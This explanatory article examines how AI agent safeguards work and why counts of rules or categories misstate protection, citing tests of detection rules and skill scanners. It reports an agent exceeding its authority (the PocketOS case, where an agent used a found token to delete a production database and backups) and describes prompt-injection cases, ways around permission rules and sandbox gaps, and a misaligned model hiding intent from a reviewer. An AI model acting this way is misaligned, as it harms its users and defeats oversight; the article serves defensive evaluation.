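# Measuring how well an AI agent is protected, and why counting rules or detectors misleads

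## AI agents, the threats to them and the safeguards that get counted

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. Each action the agent proposes, such as running a command or sending a message, is a tool call. A chatbot that goes wrong produces bad text, but an agent can also delete a database or send a password to a stranger. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor error early in a sequence of actions can grow into a serious one, and that people increasingly supervise agents only from time to time.

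Companies that build agents therefore surround them with safeguards. A safeguard is a single mechanism meant to prevent harm, such as a fixed rule, a second model that checks actions, a limit on which files the agent can change, or a person who clicks "approve". Vendors and security teams often describe this protection by counting the rules, the layers or the risks covered. These counts don't measure how often an attack or a dangerous mistake gets past all the safeguards, which depends on what each one examines.

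### One tool call, from proposal to execution

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The agent reads the test's log and a web page about the error, then proposes a shell command that would post the log to a public snippet-sharing site so that others can look at it. The AI company Anthropic describes a similar real incident with its coding agent, Claude Code, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

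A web page may carry a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in material the agent reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. Claude Code screens such material before it reaches the agent. The screen leaves suspicious text in place and adds a warning to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for, so even a correct detection helps only if the agent heeds the warning. The screen examines only incoming text, not what the agent does afterwards.

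Once the agent proposes the upload, ordinary software compares the command with a set of rules. A rule is a fixed pattern that flags or blocks matching text or actions. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules (which prompt the user), then allow rules, and the first match decides. The program enforces the outcome, whatever the model writes. Docker's agent software has the same three types of rules but checks allow before ask, so a command that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule brings up a prompt in Claude Code but runs without one in Docker's software.

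Rules are fast and predictable, but very literal. A rule that denies commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a server, does not match a push with an option before the word "push". Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, a rule against reading a secrets file blocks the agent's own file tool but not a Python script that opens the file.

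Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in auto mode, where a model reviews actions in place of the user, Claude Code lets most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder run at once. The upload is neither, so it goes to the model judge, a language model that reads a proposed action and decides whether to allow it. The judge follows instructions written in prose, which lets it weigh what a command would do against what the user wanted. In Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite shared history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. The guide also places public snippet sites outside the trusted zone until the user names one, so the judge should block the upload. The agent then receives the reason and can look for another way.

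Model judges differ in what they are given to read. Anthropic designed its judge to read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This prevents text on a hostile web page from reaching the judge directly, and prevents the agent's explanations from swaying it. However, the judge also cannot check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a feature of the coding agent Codex, does receive tool outputs. But it reviews only actions that need approval, typically because they would cross the sandbox boundary, and does not review routine work inside the sandbox.

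A sandbox is a set of permission limits that the operating system enforces on a command and on every program the command starts. It matters most when earlier checks have let something through. For example, an allow rule can approve a command before the judge receives it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which amounts to allowing nearly anything. A sandbox's limits apply however the command is worded. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* guide, sandboxed commands can by default write only inside the working folder and connect only to approved hosts.

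The sandbox also has gaps. Commands can still read most of the computer. The network filter checks the host name and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so a command can still send the log to the snippet site if that site is on the approved list. The limits apply to shell commands but not to the agent's built-in read tool, as the University of Vermont tells its users. As of May 2026, if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran commands without it.

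What an agent can touch and when it must ask are separate settings, and course slides from UT Austin organise the subject of permissions around this distinction. In auto mode, the agent must ask a person when an ask rule matches, or after the judge has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. That person may know things that no software in the stack can access, such as whether the log is confidential. They may also lack the expertise to read the command, or may have seen so many prompts that they approve out of habit. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask.

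### Lists, misses and false alarms

A deny list blocks the actions it names and allows everything else, while an allow list permits only the actions it names. A forgotten entry in a deny list lets a harmful action through, while one in an allow list only stops harmless work. An allow list loses this advantage if an entry is too broad, such as "python". Many organisations combine the two. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

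A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks. Either rate means little alone, since a safeguard that blocks everything has no misses and one that blocks nothing has no false alarms.

Both figures also depend on someone having sorted the cases into harmful and harmless, which is difficult. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of pushing code that belongs in a team's private repository, which is routine if the code goes there but a leak if it goes to a public repository. Whether a deletion is harmful can depend entirely on whether the user asked for it.

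### Four sources of harm

Of the threats to AI agents, prompt injection gets most of the attention. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, describes a case that the company Forever Security reported in October 2026. The company had found a file planted in a customer's Downloads folder, of a kind that coding agents read for instructions. The file contained an instruction to install a known malicious software package. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file got there.

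The material can also arrive by other routes. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a crafted email could expose data without any action by the user. The sender is not always a criminal. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts designed to obtain local data, as part of its measures against abuse, and said it would stop.

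A malicious plug-in or tool differs from this because the user installs it on purpose, and it can then run with the user's own privileges. Marketplaces try to guard against tampering by tying each plug-in to a specific reviewed version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Four major coding agents requested the reviewed version of a plug-in but never checked that the code they received matched it. This was a disclosed weakness rather than a known attack, but it meant that a safeguard that appeared to be in place did not guard against tampering.

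An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. One form of this is overstepping, in which the agent understands the task but goes beyond what its user authorised. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing routine work in a test environment of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. According to the founder's account in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, searched unrelated files, found an access token and used it to delete the company's production database and its backups on the same storage. The founder explains in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that the company had created the token only to manage web domains and did not know that it carried authority over everything else.

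An honest mistake looks similar from outside, but the agent stays within its task and is wrong about the facts. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* covers a case from September 2026. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives more detail and identifies the agent as Claude Code. A developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. While clearing out a test copy, the agent mistook 614 links to the live files for ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, though only about 7,300 were supposed to be deleted.

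These cases call for quite different safeguards. A screen for prompt injection would have found nothing in either of the last two, because neither involved hostile text. A judge that reads only the user's request and the agent's commands might well have stopped the search for credentials at PocketOS. It would have been less likely to catch the problem with the linked folders, because a command to clear out a test copy matches the request, and the judge would not have seen the links on the disk. A token that could only manage domains would have protected the PocketOS database whatever the agent tried.

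Anthropic's threat model includes one more cause, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could word its requests innocently or do harm inside the sandbox.

### The counts in use

A mechanism count expresses protection as a number of rules, detectors, layers or categories. Several kinds are in use, and the stack above has examples of most of them.

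| Kind of count | Example | What one unit amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Anthropic gave auto mode "more than twenty block rules" at first; its list of blocked actions in late 2026 has about 45 entries | A line of text, which may name one command or six |
| Detectors | A screen on what the agent reads, plus a model judge | A model or filter; a judge that works in two stages could count as one or two |
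| Layers | Anthropic counts two, one for what the agent reads and one for what it does | A point at which something can warn about or stop an action; adding rules, sandbox and human prompt makes five |
| Deny-list categories | Four groups at Anthropic, four at OpenAI | A heading over a family of forbidden actions |
| Risk categories "covered" | A vendor matches its safeguards to the entries of a published threat list | An entry with at least one safeguard beside it |

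The two fours in the table do not correspond. Anthropic puts destroying data and leaking it in one group, and OpenAI lists them separately.

The founder of PocketOS could not have learned much about the risk to the database from any of these numbers. Assessing that risk requires knowing what the safeguards protect against, such as an outsider, a bad plug-in or the agent's own errors, and which threat vectors (the routes by which harm can reach or leave the agent) they cover. It also requires knowing how often harm gets through on those routes and how much harmless work the safeguards block.

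## Reading a claim stated as a number of rules or categories

Agent Threat Rules is a free, open set of detection rules for AI agents, maintained solely by Adam Lin. Each rule is a short text file that holds a pattern to search for, the kind of text to search (a message, a tool call, a plug-in's instructions) and a few examples that should or should not match. The project advertises its size and breadth but also publishes its test results, including the poor ones, so anyone can compare the two. It reports that Microsoft and Cisco have merged its rules into their own security tools.

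### Rules and categories over 2026

Lin (2026) reported 108 rules in April, up from 61 in the previous version of the paper. By mid-June there were 652. The total at any one time can be hard to determine. Socket's late-May package listing, *agent-threat-rules*, reproduces the project's own description, which gives 450 rules in the headline, 444 in a note about standards and 421 in the table of categories. Some of these totals are probably out of date.

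The coverage claims, by contrast, hardly changed. The security non-profit OWASP publishes a list of ten risk categories for AI agents, and Lin already claimed to cover all ten in April. SAFE-MCP is a catalogue of 85 techniques for attacking the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Agent Threat Rules' *SAFE-MCP Gap Analysis* (2026), dated 28 March, claimed coverage of 78 of the 85, and the figure was still 78 in June.

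The gap analysis also explains why the rules could not detect the remaining techniques (it gives their number as seven but describes six). A program that breaks out of its sandbox does so while running and leaves no text to match. A text pattern cannot match an instruction drawn inside an image. Both coverage figures were therefore at or near their maximum when the rule set was about a sixth of its June size, and they could not show what the next 544 rules added.

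### What the recall figures show

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a safeguard catches. The project measured recall on many test sets on 23 May and again on 16 June, after adding at least 200 rules.

| Test set | Samples | Recall, May | Recall, June | Do the rules target these attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak (NVIDIA's testing tool), jailbreaks collected online | 650 | 98.0% | 97.2% | Yes |
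| garak, all attack families | 3,475 | 38.5% | 38.3% | Some of them |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% | 69.6% | Yes |
| PINT | 850 | 63.2% | 63.6% | Yes |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1.3% | 2.1% | No |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2.5% | 2.8% | No |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 5.0% | 6.0% | No |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0.0% | 0.0% | The project counts this as a gap |
| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0.0% | 0.0% | The project counts this as a gap |

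The single-digit scores on AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench should not count against the rules, because these benchmarks test whether a model refuses requests for harmful content, such as how to make a bomb. Agent Threat Rules looks for attempts to manipulate an agent, and the project reasonably argues that harmful requests should be handled by model training and content moderation.

The zeros are a bigger problem. The project describes PromptBench and PromptInject as collections of reworded attacks, which its patterns cannot match. In Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, Lin points out that every rule in these evaluations had passed its own tests. This is possible because an experimental rule needs only one example that it should flag and one that it should ignore, and a stable rule needs five of each. Passing these tests shows that the pattern works as intended, but not how many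 attackers would use that wording.

The two garak scores differ by almost 60 points, and the project publicly quotes the higher one. It explains that the full collection includes attack families it deliberately doesn't cover, such as encoded text. However, its table of categories says its prompt-injection rules catch encoded payloads, so some of the attacks it misses seem to be ones it claims to catch.

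A similar problem affects its figure for malicious plug-ins. The project's fundraising page, Open Collective's *Agent Threat Rules*, advertised "96.9% recall on 498 real attack samples". *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which combines 13 public collections, lists this one as 32 malicious plug-ins and 466 harmless ones, 498 in total. A recall of 96.9% is 31 of the 32 malicious plug-ins, so the project's later improvement to 100% would amount to detecting one more.

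The README also gives a false-alarm rate of 0.0% for nearly every test set. Most of these sets contain only attacks, so they have no harmless samples to flag by mistake, and the project records the undefined rate as zero. The default setting, which runs every rule except retired ones, wrongly flagged about 9% of a separate collection of 65,000 harmless samples. A stricter setting that runs only the most mature rules flagged about 0.24%, but the project acknowledges that it catches fewer attacks. The June figures, including the 97%, come from the default setting, so the 0.24% does not apply to them.

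### Why protection does not grow with the count

Rules overlap. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, gathered 115,209 patterns from public collections of malware signatures and similar rules, and had 58,674 left after removing duplicates and unusable entries. Even rules that are written differently may catch the same attacks, in which case the second adds nothing. But a single rule can also matter a great deal. The project traced its small drop on the garak jailbreaks, about five samples, to one rule it had retired. The 200 or more rules it had added in the meantime did not make up for the loss.

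Counting alerts works no better than counting rules. When Truong-Le and colleagues ran one of the signature collections on 140 plug-ins, the harmless ones set off an average of 106 alerts each and the malicious ones 60.

Rules also cluster around the threats that are easiest to write rules for. In June, 223 of the 652 rules dealt with prompt injection and only five with data poisoning, which includes tampering with an agent's memory or the documents it consults. Nothing suggests that prompt injection is 45 times as dangerous. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) offers an explanation: some threats have a fixed signature, such as a command that wipes a disk, while others depend on intent. An engineer who reads a stored password to fix a fault may use the same command as a thief, so a rule that blocks the thief would also block the engineer.

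To test whether more rules would help, Yang wrote an extra pack of rules for cloud systems and tried it on actions that weren't used to write the rules. The share of correct decisions rose from 48% to 56%. In three categories that depend on intent, it stayed the same, at 29% for databases, 59% for monitoring and 50% for software supply chains. Four model judges scored about 84% to 85% overall on the same actions. Yang designed the system being evaluated and tested it on a collection that consists mainly of intent-dependent attacks, so the size of the gap between rules and judges partly reflects that choice. But that doesn't explain why a determined attempt to add rules had no effect on these three categories.

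Language adds another difficulty because an instruction can be phrased in endless ways. The Agent Threat Rules project concedes in *Research* that rephrasing can defeat any of its patterns. It also described them all as English-only, although later versions list some for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Adversa AI, a security company that makes a rival product, found five scanners that flagged a stock English prompt injection but missed both a paraphrase and a Spanish translation of it.

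Category totals can also mislead, because a single rule is enough for a category to count as covered. In May, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. An automated Microsoft coding agent then submitted four test cases to Agent Threat Rules, which released two rules in response just over two hours later. The project notes that these rules matched only two of the four cases, but its table of known vulnerabilities still lists both flaws next to a rule. Coverage percentages for ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attackers' techniques, can mislead in the same way.

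Publishing a count also creates an incentive to raise it, an example of Goodhart's law. The fundraising page lists "420+ rules" before any result. Anyone can propose a new rule by describing an attack and giving one example, and a bot then drafts the proposal. This is a sensible way to collect knowledge from many people, but it makes the total easy to increase.

An earlier version of the system in Yang's *AgentTrust* (2026) came with 170 rules and left out four others that matched only the invented web addresses in a benchmark. Those four could have raised both the rule count and the benchmark score without protecting anyone.

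### Why a deny list stays incomplete

Whoever writes a deny list has to anticipate every harmful action. In the typical configuration of that earlier AgentTrust, for example, an action that matches no rule or pattern goes ahead. Adding a category helps only with the actions someone has listed under it.

The gaps exist partly because an agent can reach most goals in several ways. For example, a reworded "git push" or a short Python script gets past Claude Code's rules. Developers can add a rule for each gap, but the agent can use a general-purpose programming language to write commands that nobody has listed.

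An attacker targeting an agent may not need to supply a command. Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) points out that a plug-in can ask for something in ordinary English and leave the agent to work out how to do it. A scanner that searches the plug-in for forbidden commands would then find none. Snyk, which sells a competing scanner, built a fake deployment plug-in that quietly sent the computer's name to a remote server. It then had a coding agent use Skill Defender, a community scanner, to check the installed plug-ins. Skill Defender reported no findings for the fake plug-in and 20 for itself, because its own files contained the phrases it was looking for.

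Some failures depend on context, and adding more rules can't fix them. Agent Threat Rules gives the example of an instruction to delete all records, which may be an attack or a routine request. At PocketOS, a rule against deletion would have stopped the agent, but also every deletion the company wanted. Whoever writes the rules has to choose between allowing some harmful actions and blocking some legitimate ones, unless something outside the rules can tell them apart.

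### Tests of skill scanners

The best comparative evidence comes from scanners for skills, which are plug-ins made of written instructions, often with scripts attached. Adversa ran seven scanners on 7,797 skills, 4,000 of them harmless, with any optional model judges turned off. It describes the size of four of the scanners in some detail.

| Scanner | Size | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
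|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Security Scan | 13 rules | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| HackMyAgent | 209 checks | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| AI Skill Scanner | 235 rules | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Skill Antivirus | about 250 patterns | 58.0% | 52.0% |

The scanner with the fewest rules caught the most malicious skills, but it flagged almost the same share of the harmless ones. Flagging 63% of the skills at random would have worked about as well. HackMyAgent flagged harmless skills slightly more often than malicious ones, even though it ranked first on a public leaderboard whose harmless samples are shorter and simpler than real skills. Cisco's scanner (33.0% caught, 8.6% falsely flagged) and NVIDIA's (43.8% and 20.9%) flagged malicious skills more often than harmless ones, but each missed more than half of the attacks.

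There are reasons to treat these figures with caution besides Adversa's commercial interest. About 13% of the malicious entries were empty folders, so no scanner that reads content could have caught more than 87%. Adversa also had to rebuild several of the scanners. Its most striking claim, that none of them beat a policy of flagging everything, uses F1, a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Nearly half of the skills in the test were malicious, which raises that policy's score. The score would be much lower in a marketplace where most skills are harmless.

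*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduced the collection that Adversa used and tested 12 scanner configurations on it. Its results were similar to Adversa's for Cisco's rules, which caught 35.6% of attacks and falsely flagged 9.6% of harmless skills, but very different for Skill Security Scan, which caught 8.7% and falsely flagged 21.5%. The two teams may have used different versions of the scanner or different thresholds for raising an alarm. Knowing that Skill Security Scan has 13 rules would not have helped anyone predict whether it catches 9% of attacks or 63%.

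Detection also depends heavily on the type of attack. Guo and colleagues found that Cisco's rules caught 46.9% of the attacks hidden in code and 18.7% of those hidden in instructions. When they scored the scanners on only the 703 malicious skills they had collected from public sources, recall for VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, was 66 points higher than on the full set, and it moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, and most of them delivered malware through a fake software requirement, a pattern that VirusTotal was good at recognising.

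Several other teams have tested Cisco's scanner, which makes it possible to see how far results for a single product can vary.

| Test | Configuration | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Rules, any finding counts | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules, medium severity or above | 47.3% | 17.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules, high severity or above | 6.7% | 1.3% |
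| Truong-Le and colleagues | Rules, any finding counts | 91% | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | With a model judge | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With a model judge | 85% | 67% |
| Guo and colleagues | With a model judge | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| SkillSentry | With a model judge | 97.0% | 53.7% |

The first three rows come from *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same rules on the same 1,650 skills and changed only how severe a finding had to be to count. That change lowered recall from 82.0% to 6.7%. The rows with a model judge are harder to compare because the teams used different skills, thresholds and, in some cases, models. Still, they show that "rules plus an AI judge" is no more informative than a rule count. The last row is from *SkillSentry* (2026). Like the papers by Yang and colleagues and by Truong-Le and colleagues, it introduces a scanner that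 outperforms Cisco's overall in its authors' own tests. Guo and colleagues were not promoting a scanner.

### What counts are good for

A count works well when it counts items on a finite list. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a tool with 1,443 rules that check 75 AI software components for versions with known vulnerabilities. Attackers cannot reword a version number, and each rule corresponds to a published warning. If publishers have issued 50 new warnings and the tool has gained 10 rules, at least 40 of those warnings still need a rule.

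Counts also help a team maintain its rules, because it needs to know how many it has, how many lack tests and how many it has retired. The Agent Threat Rules project could explain its drop on the garak jailbreaks because it records which version produced each result. A count of zero is often the most useful. According to Adversa, Skill Security Scan has no detection for prompt injection, which is more useful for a buyer to know than what its 13 other rules cover.

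More rules sometimes bring more protection. With 61 rules, Agent Threat Rules had a recall of 39.9% on PINT, a benchmark of 850 samples for testing prompt-injection detectors. Lin reports a recall of 61.4% with 108 rules. The 47 additional rules therefore brought a substantial gain of 21.5 percentage points.

Recall then levelled off. It was 63.2% in May and 63.6% in June, so the next 544 rules added about two points. Those rules may still be useful, since many of the later ones deal with leaked data and poisoned tools, which a prompt-injection benchmark may hardly test. The early gain is also somewhat doubtful, because developers who can see a benchmark may write rules to fit it. By June the project had relabelled the set as "PINT-format", made up of public samples from other sources, so the score may not be comparable with results on PINT itself.

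A larger rule set can also help by raising fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues compared ClawVet, a scanner with 54 patterns, with the 530 patterns that form the first stage of their own system. The larger set caught 135 of 150 malicious skills and ClawVet caught 134, but the larger set flagged only 27.1% of harmless skills, compared with 50.4% for ClawVet. These are different products, so the number of patterns may not explain the difference in false alarms.

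### Questions to ask about a count

Someone who has to judge a claim such as "450 rules" or "10 of 10 categories" can ask the following.

1. What is one unit, and how many are left without the duplicates, drafts and retired rules?
2. How many of them run in the configuration on offer? Adversa found that AI Skill Scanner's offline mode skips several categories, including tool poisoning, when it reads a skill's main file. Nothing in its output mentions this.
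3. What happens to an action that matches nothing?
4. For each category marked as covered, how many different attacks did someone actually run, and how many got through? Reading the rules is a poor substitute. Adversa first predicted the scanners' behaviour from their source code and was wrong in 53 of 77 cases.
5. Who wrote the test attacks, and could the authors of the rules see them beforehand?
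6. How many harmful samples does the recall figure rest on, and how many harmless ones did the same configuration flag?
7. What did the latest batch of rules catch that the older ones missed?
8. Which kinds of harm have no rule at all, and does anything other than a rule stand in their way?

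## Choosing the quantity to measure

Even with good answers to these questions, a buyer has to decide which figure to rely on. Computer security researchers argued about this long before AI agents existed, and much of what they worked out applies to agents too.

### Four types of measure

*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), published by the US standards agency NIST, sorts measures into four types. Implementation measures record how far an organisation has put its safeguards in place, such as the percentage of systems with up-to-date patches. Effectiveness measures show how well the safeguards work. Efficiency measures track how soon a safeguard gives useful feedback and how soon someone acts on it. Impact measures cover the consequences for the organisation, such as the cost of incidents or a loss of public trust.

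A rule count is closest to an implementation measure, but it is a weak one because implementation measures are usually percentages, and "450 rules" has no total to compare it with. The share of a company's agents that run the current rules with the sandbox on would be more informative. The company might measure effectiveness by the share of test attacks that get through, efficiency by the time it takes someone to halt an agent that has gone wrong, and impact by the yearly cost of the data its agents destroy or leak.

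Schroeder and colleagues advise organisations to keep implementation measures permanently as a record of what exists, but to shift attention to the other types once the safeguards are in place. They also warn that an accurate figure can be irrelevant. For example, if a company mainly needs its public website to stay up, the average number of port scans (probes for open connections) per day matters little.

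### Criteria for a good metric

The best-known criteria come from Andrew Jaquith's book *Security Metrics*, which Rothman treats as required reading in *Security Benchmarking, Going Beyond Metrics* (2011). Jaquith wants a metric that people can measure consistently, without subjective judgement, and gather cheaply. It should be a true number or a percentage rather than a label such as "high". It should also have a unit and be specific enough for decision-makers to act on.

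*Directions in Security Metrics Research* (Jansen, 2009), another NIST report, focuses more on whether the number reflects security at all. Its main distinction, summarised in *Security Metrics* (Radack, 2010), is between correctness and effectiveness. A safeguard is correct if it does what its specification requires, and effective if it withstands attacks. The Agent Threat Rules patterns that passed their own tests but caught none of the reworded attacks were correct but not effective. Jansen also cautions that measurements of the parts may not apply to the whole, since connecting two secure systems can create an insecure one.

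The table applies both sets of criteria to a rule count and to the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases that every safeguard in a stack lets through.

| Criterion | Number of rules | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Different evaluators get the same result | Yes, if they agree on what one rule is | Only if they use the same attacks, settings and definition of harm, and enough runs to even out the agent's varying behaviour |
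| Cheap to gather | Yes, a script can count them | No, someone has to build the attacks, run them and check the outcomes |
| A number with a unit | Yes, but the units differ greatly in size | Yes, a percentage of the harmful cases tested |
| Helps with a decision | Mostly with maintaining the rules | Yes, it can show which of two configurations lets less through |
| Reflects correctness and effectiveness | Neither | Effectiveness, against the attacks tested |
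| Applies to the whole system | No | Yes, if the test runs all the safeguards together |

The rule count does best on consistency and cost, so a checklist that weighted every criterion equally might favour it. Rothman made a similar complaint at a workshop on security metrics. According to a summary published by USENIX, an association for computing researchers, Rothman dismissed Jaquith's list and told the audience to measure "to make a difference", not to satisfy "the counting instinct". Dismissing the list goes too far, because a figure that nobody can reproduce is of little use to a buyer, but relevance to the decision should come first.

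The joint miss rate also has the advantage of being a rate rather than a count. *The Denominator* (Geer, 2015) discusses the argument that counts of cybercrime mislead unless they come with a measure of the opportunity for crime. Counts of attacks blocked by an agent's safeguards mislead in the same way, because blocking 30 attacks is an excellent result if 31 arrived but a terrible one if 3,000 did.

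However, a rate is only as useful as the test used to measure it. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of phishing tests, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. A badly designed test may produce a better success rate but reveal less about how staff would handle a convincing email. Similarly, a vendor can get a low joint miss rate by testing with easy attacks.

### Counting an attacker's openings

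Some counts do bear on security more directly. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing the security of two versions of a system by counting the opportunities for attack, instead of bugs in the code or published vulnerability reports. Manadhata and Wing later developed this into a formal metric.

In their version, the attack surface consists of the resources an attacker can use to cause damage. These are methods (operations the program can carry out), channels (connections into or out of it) and data items (such as files it reads or writes). Each resource contributes the ratio of its damage potential to the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a method, the damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights the attacker must have. Adding up the ratios for each kind of resource gives three totals.

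Suppose an agent has a tool that can delete any database, and any incoming email can trigger it. If the security team rates the damage potential at 10 and the effort at 1, the tool contributes 10 to the attack surface. Requiring an administrator's login might raise the effort to 5, which would cut the contribution to 2. Replacing the tool with one that can only read data, with a damage potential of 2, would also cut it to 2. Adding 50 rules about what the tool may delete would leave the contribution at 10, because the formula has no term for them.

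Closing an opening stops every attack that depends on it, including attacks nobody has thought of, whereas a new rule may stop nothing. This is the main difference between measuring the attack surface and counting a defender's mechanisms. The attack surface also grows when a company connects a new plug-in, even if the company installs another scanner the same day.

The metric has its own weaknesses. A rule that stops many attacks does not improve the score. The score depends on how the team rates privileges and access rights, and it does not measure the probability of being attacked. A system with few openings may still have a serious flaw behind one of them. The metric is also defined in terms of an attacker, although reducing an agent's privileges limits the damage from its own mistakes too.

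### The case against measuring security

In "Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis" (2009), Vilhelm Verendel reviewed attempts to quantify security and found that researchers had seldom validated their methods against empirical data. A formula can be precise and still fail to predict which systems attackers will break into. The same doubt applies to the weights used to measure an attack surface.

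*Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a reply on the security blog Shostack + Friends, objects that Verendel's hypothesis that numbers can correctly represent security is too broad. No number correctly represents a person's health either, but many aspects of health are useful to measure. This is a fair point about the hypothesis, but it doesn't supply the missing validation. Blood pressure is useful because doctors have shown that it is related to heart attacks and strokes, and a security metric needs similar evidence that it is related to incidents.

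In more recent NIST advice, Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between mathematical models and real systems makes perfect measurement difficult, and they recommend experimenting with relative metrics over time. For an agent, this means a test result is more reliable for comparing two configurations than for forecasting how many attacks will succeed next year.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a single break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a break-in may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't prove the password is safe or refute the claim that a longer one is necessary.

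If a vendor claims that its safeguards are sufficient to prevent data theft, one successful theft refutes the claim. But no observation can refute a claim that a particular rule is necessary, because that would require a system that lacks the rule and is known to be secure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. New attacks can therefore justify adding safeguards, but no observation can justify removing one. Herley points out that this asymmetry also leaves no systematic way to rank safeguards by importance. The asymmetry may also partly explain why rule counts tend to rise.

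Testing the weaker claim that a safeguard improves security is not much easier. Herley gives three reasons why a useful safeguard might make no visible difference. It may be a backup, like the lifeboats on a ship that never sinks. Attackers may ignore the route it protects because they have an easier one. Or the attack it prevents may be very rare. If the attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers would probably need to observe millions of users for several years to detect the safeguard's effect.

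Herley partly solves this by stating the conditions under which the safeguard should make an observable difference. "This model judge makes the agent safer" is too vague to test. A testable claim is that, when 500 specified web pages with hidden instructions reach the agent, fewer of them lead to a data leak with the judge on than with it off. If the judge doesn't reduce the number of leaks, the claim is false, though a reduction would not show that the agent is secure.

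*Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a more hopeful view of the same asymmetry. It proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do in Karl Popper's philosophy. A successful attack can then be useful because it forces people to correct or narrow the claim. This only works for claims that an attack could contradict, unlike a company's claim to have 450 rules.

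### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Potential Abuse of Metrics and Economic Value of Metrics* describes a software development organisation that counted its open bug reports every Friday at noon. Product managers routinely closed reports at about 11 a.m. and reopened them in the afternoon.

Vendors can also manipulate measured detection rates. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reports that three antivirus testing labs accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of submitting a product that ran a rival's detection engine, while giving customers one that ran Qihoo's own by default. The labs withdrew Qihoo's certifications for that year. Qihoo denied supplying a different version, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus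 testing firms in software dispute*. A company that sells safeguards for agents could be similarly tempted to have them tested at a setting too strict for everyday work.

*Potential Abuse of Metrics* recommends using several measures together, which makes it harder to manipulate one without being noticed. For an agent's safeguards, the obvious pair is the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, both measured on the same configuration.

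### From rules written to harm prevented

At a hypothetical company, an agent answers support tickets and can look up customer records and send emails. The security team has written 200 rules that scan incoming tickets for hidden instructions. To test the rules, the team prepares 100 tickets that each tell the agent to email customer records to an outsider.

| Link in the chain | Result | What can break |
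|---|---|---|
| Rules written | 200 | Some rules duplicate others or cover threats this agent doesn't face |
| Rules running | 160 | Some are drafts, and staff have switched off others that raised too many false alarms |
| Attacks flagged | 60 of 100 | The rules miss reworded or translated instructions, and don't scan attachments |
| Attacks stopped | 54 of 100 | The software refers 10 flagged tickets to an employee, who approves 6 out of habit |
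| Leaks prevented | 12 of 100 | Many of the stopped attacks would have failed anyway |
| Harm prevented in real use | Unknown | Real attacks may be rarer, better written or more damaging than the test tickets |

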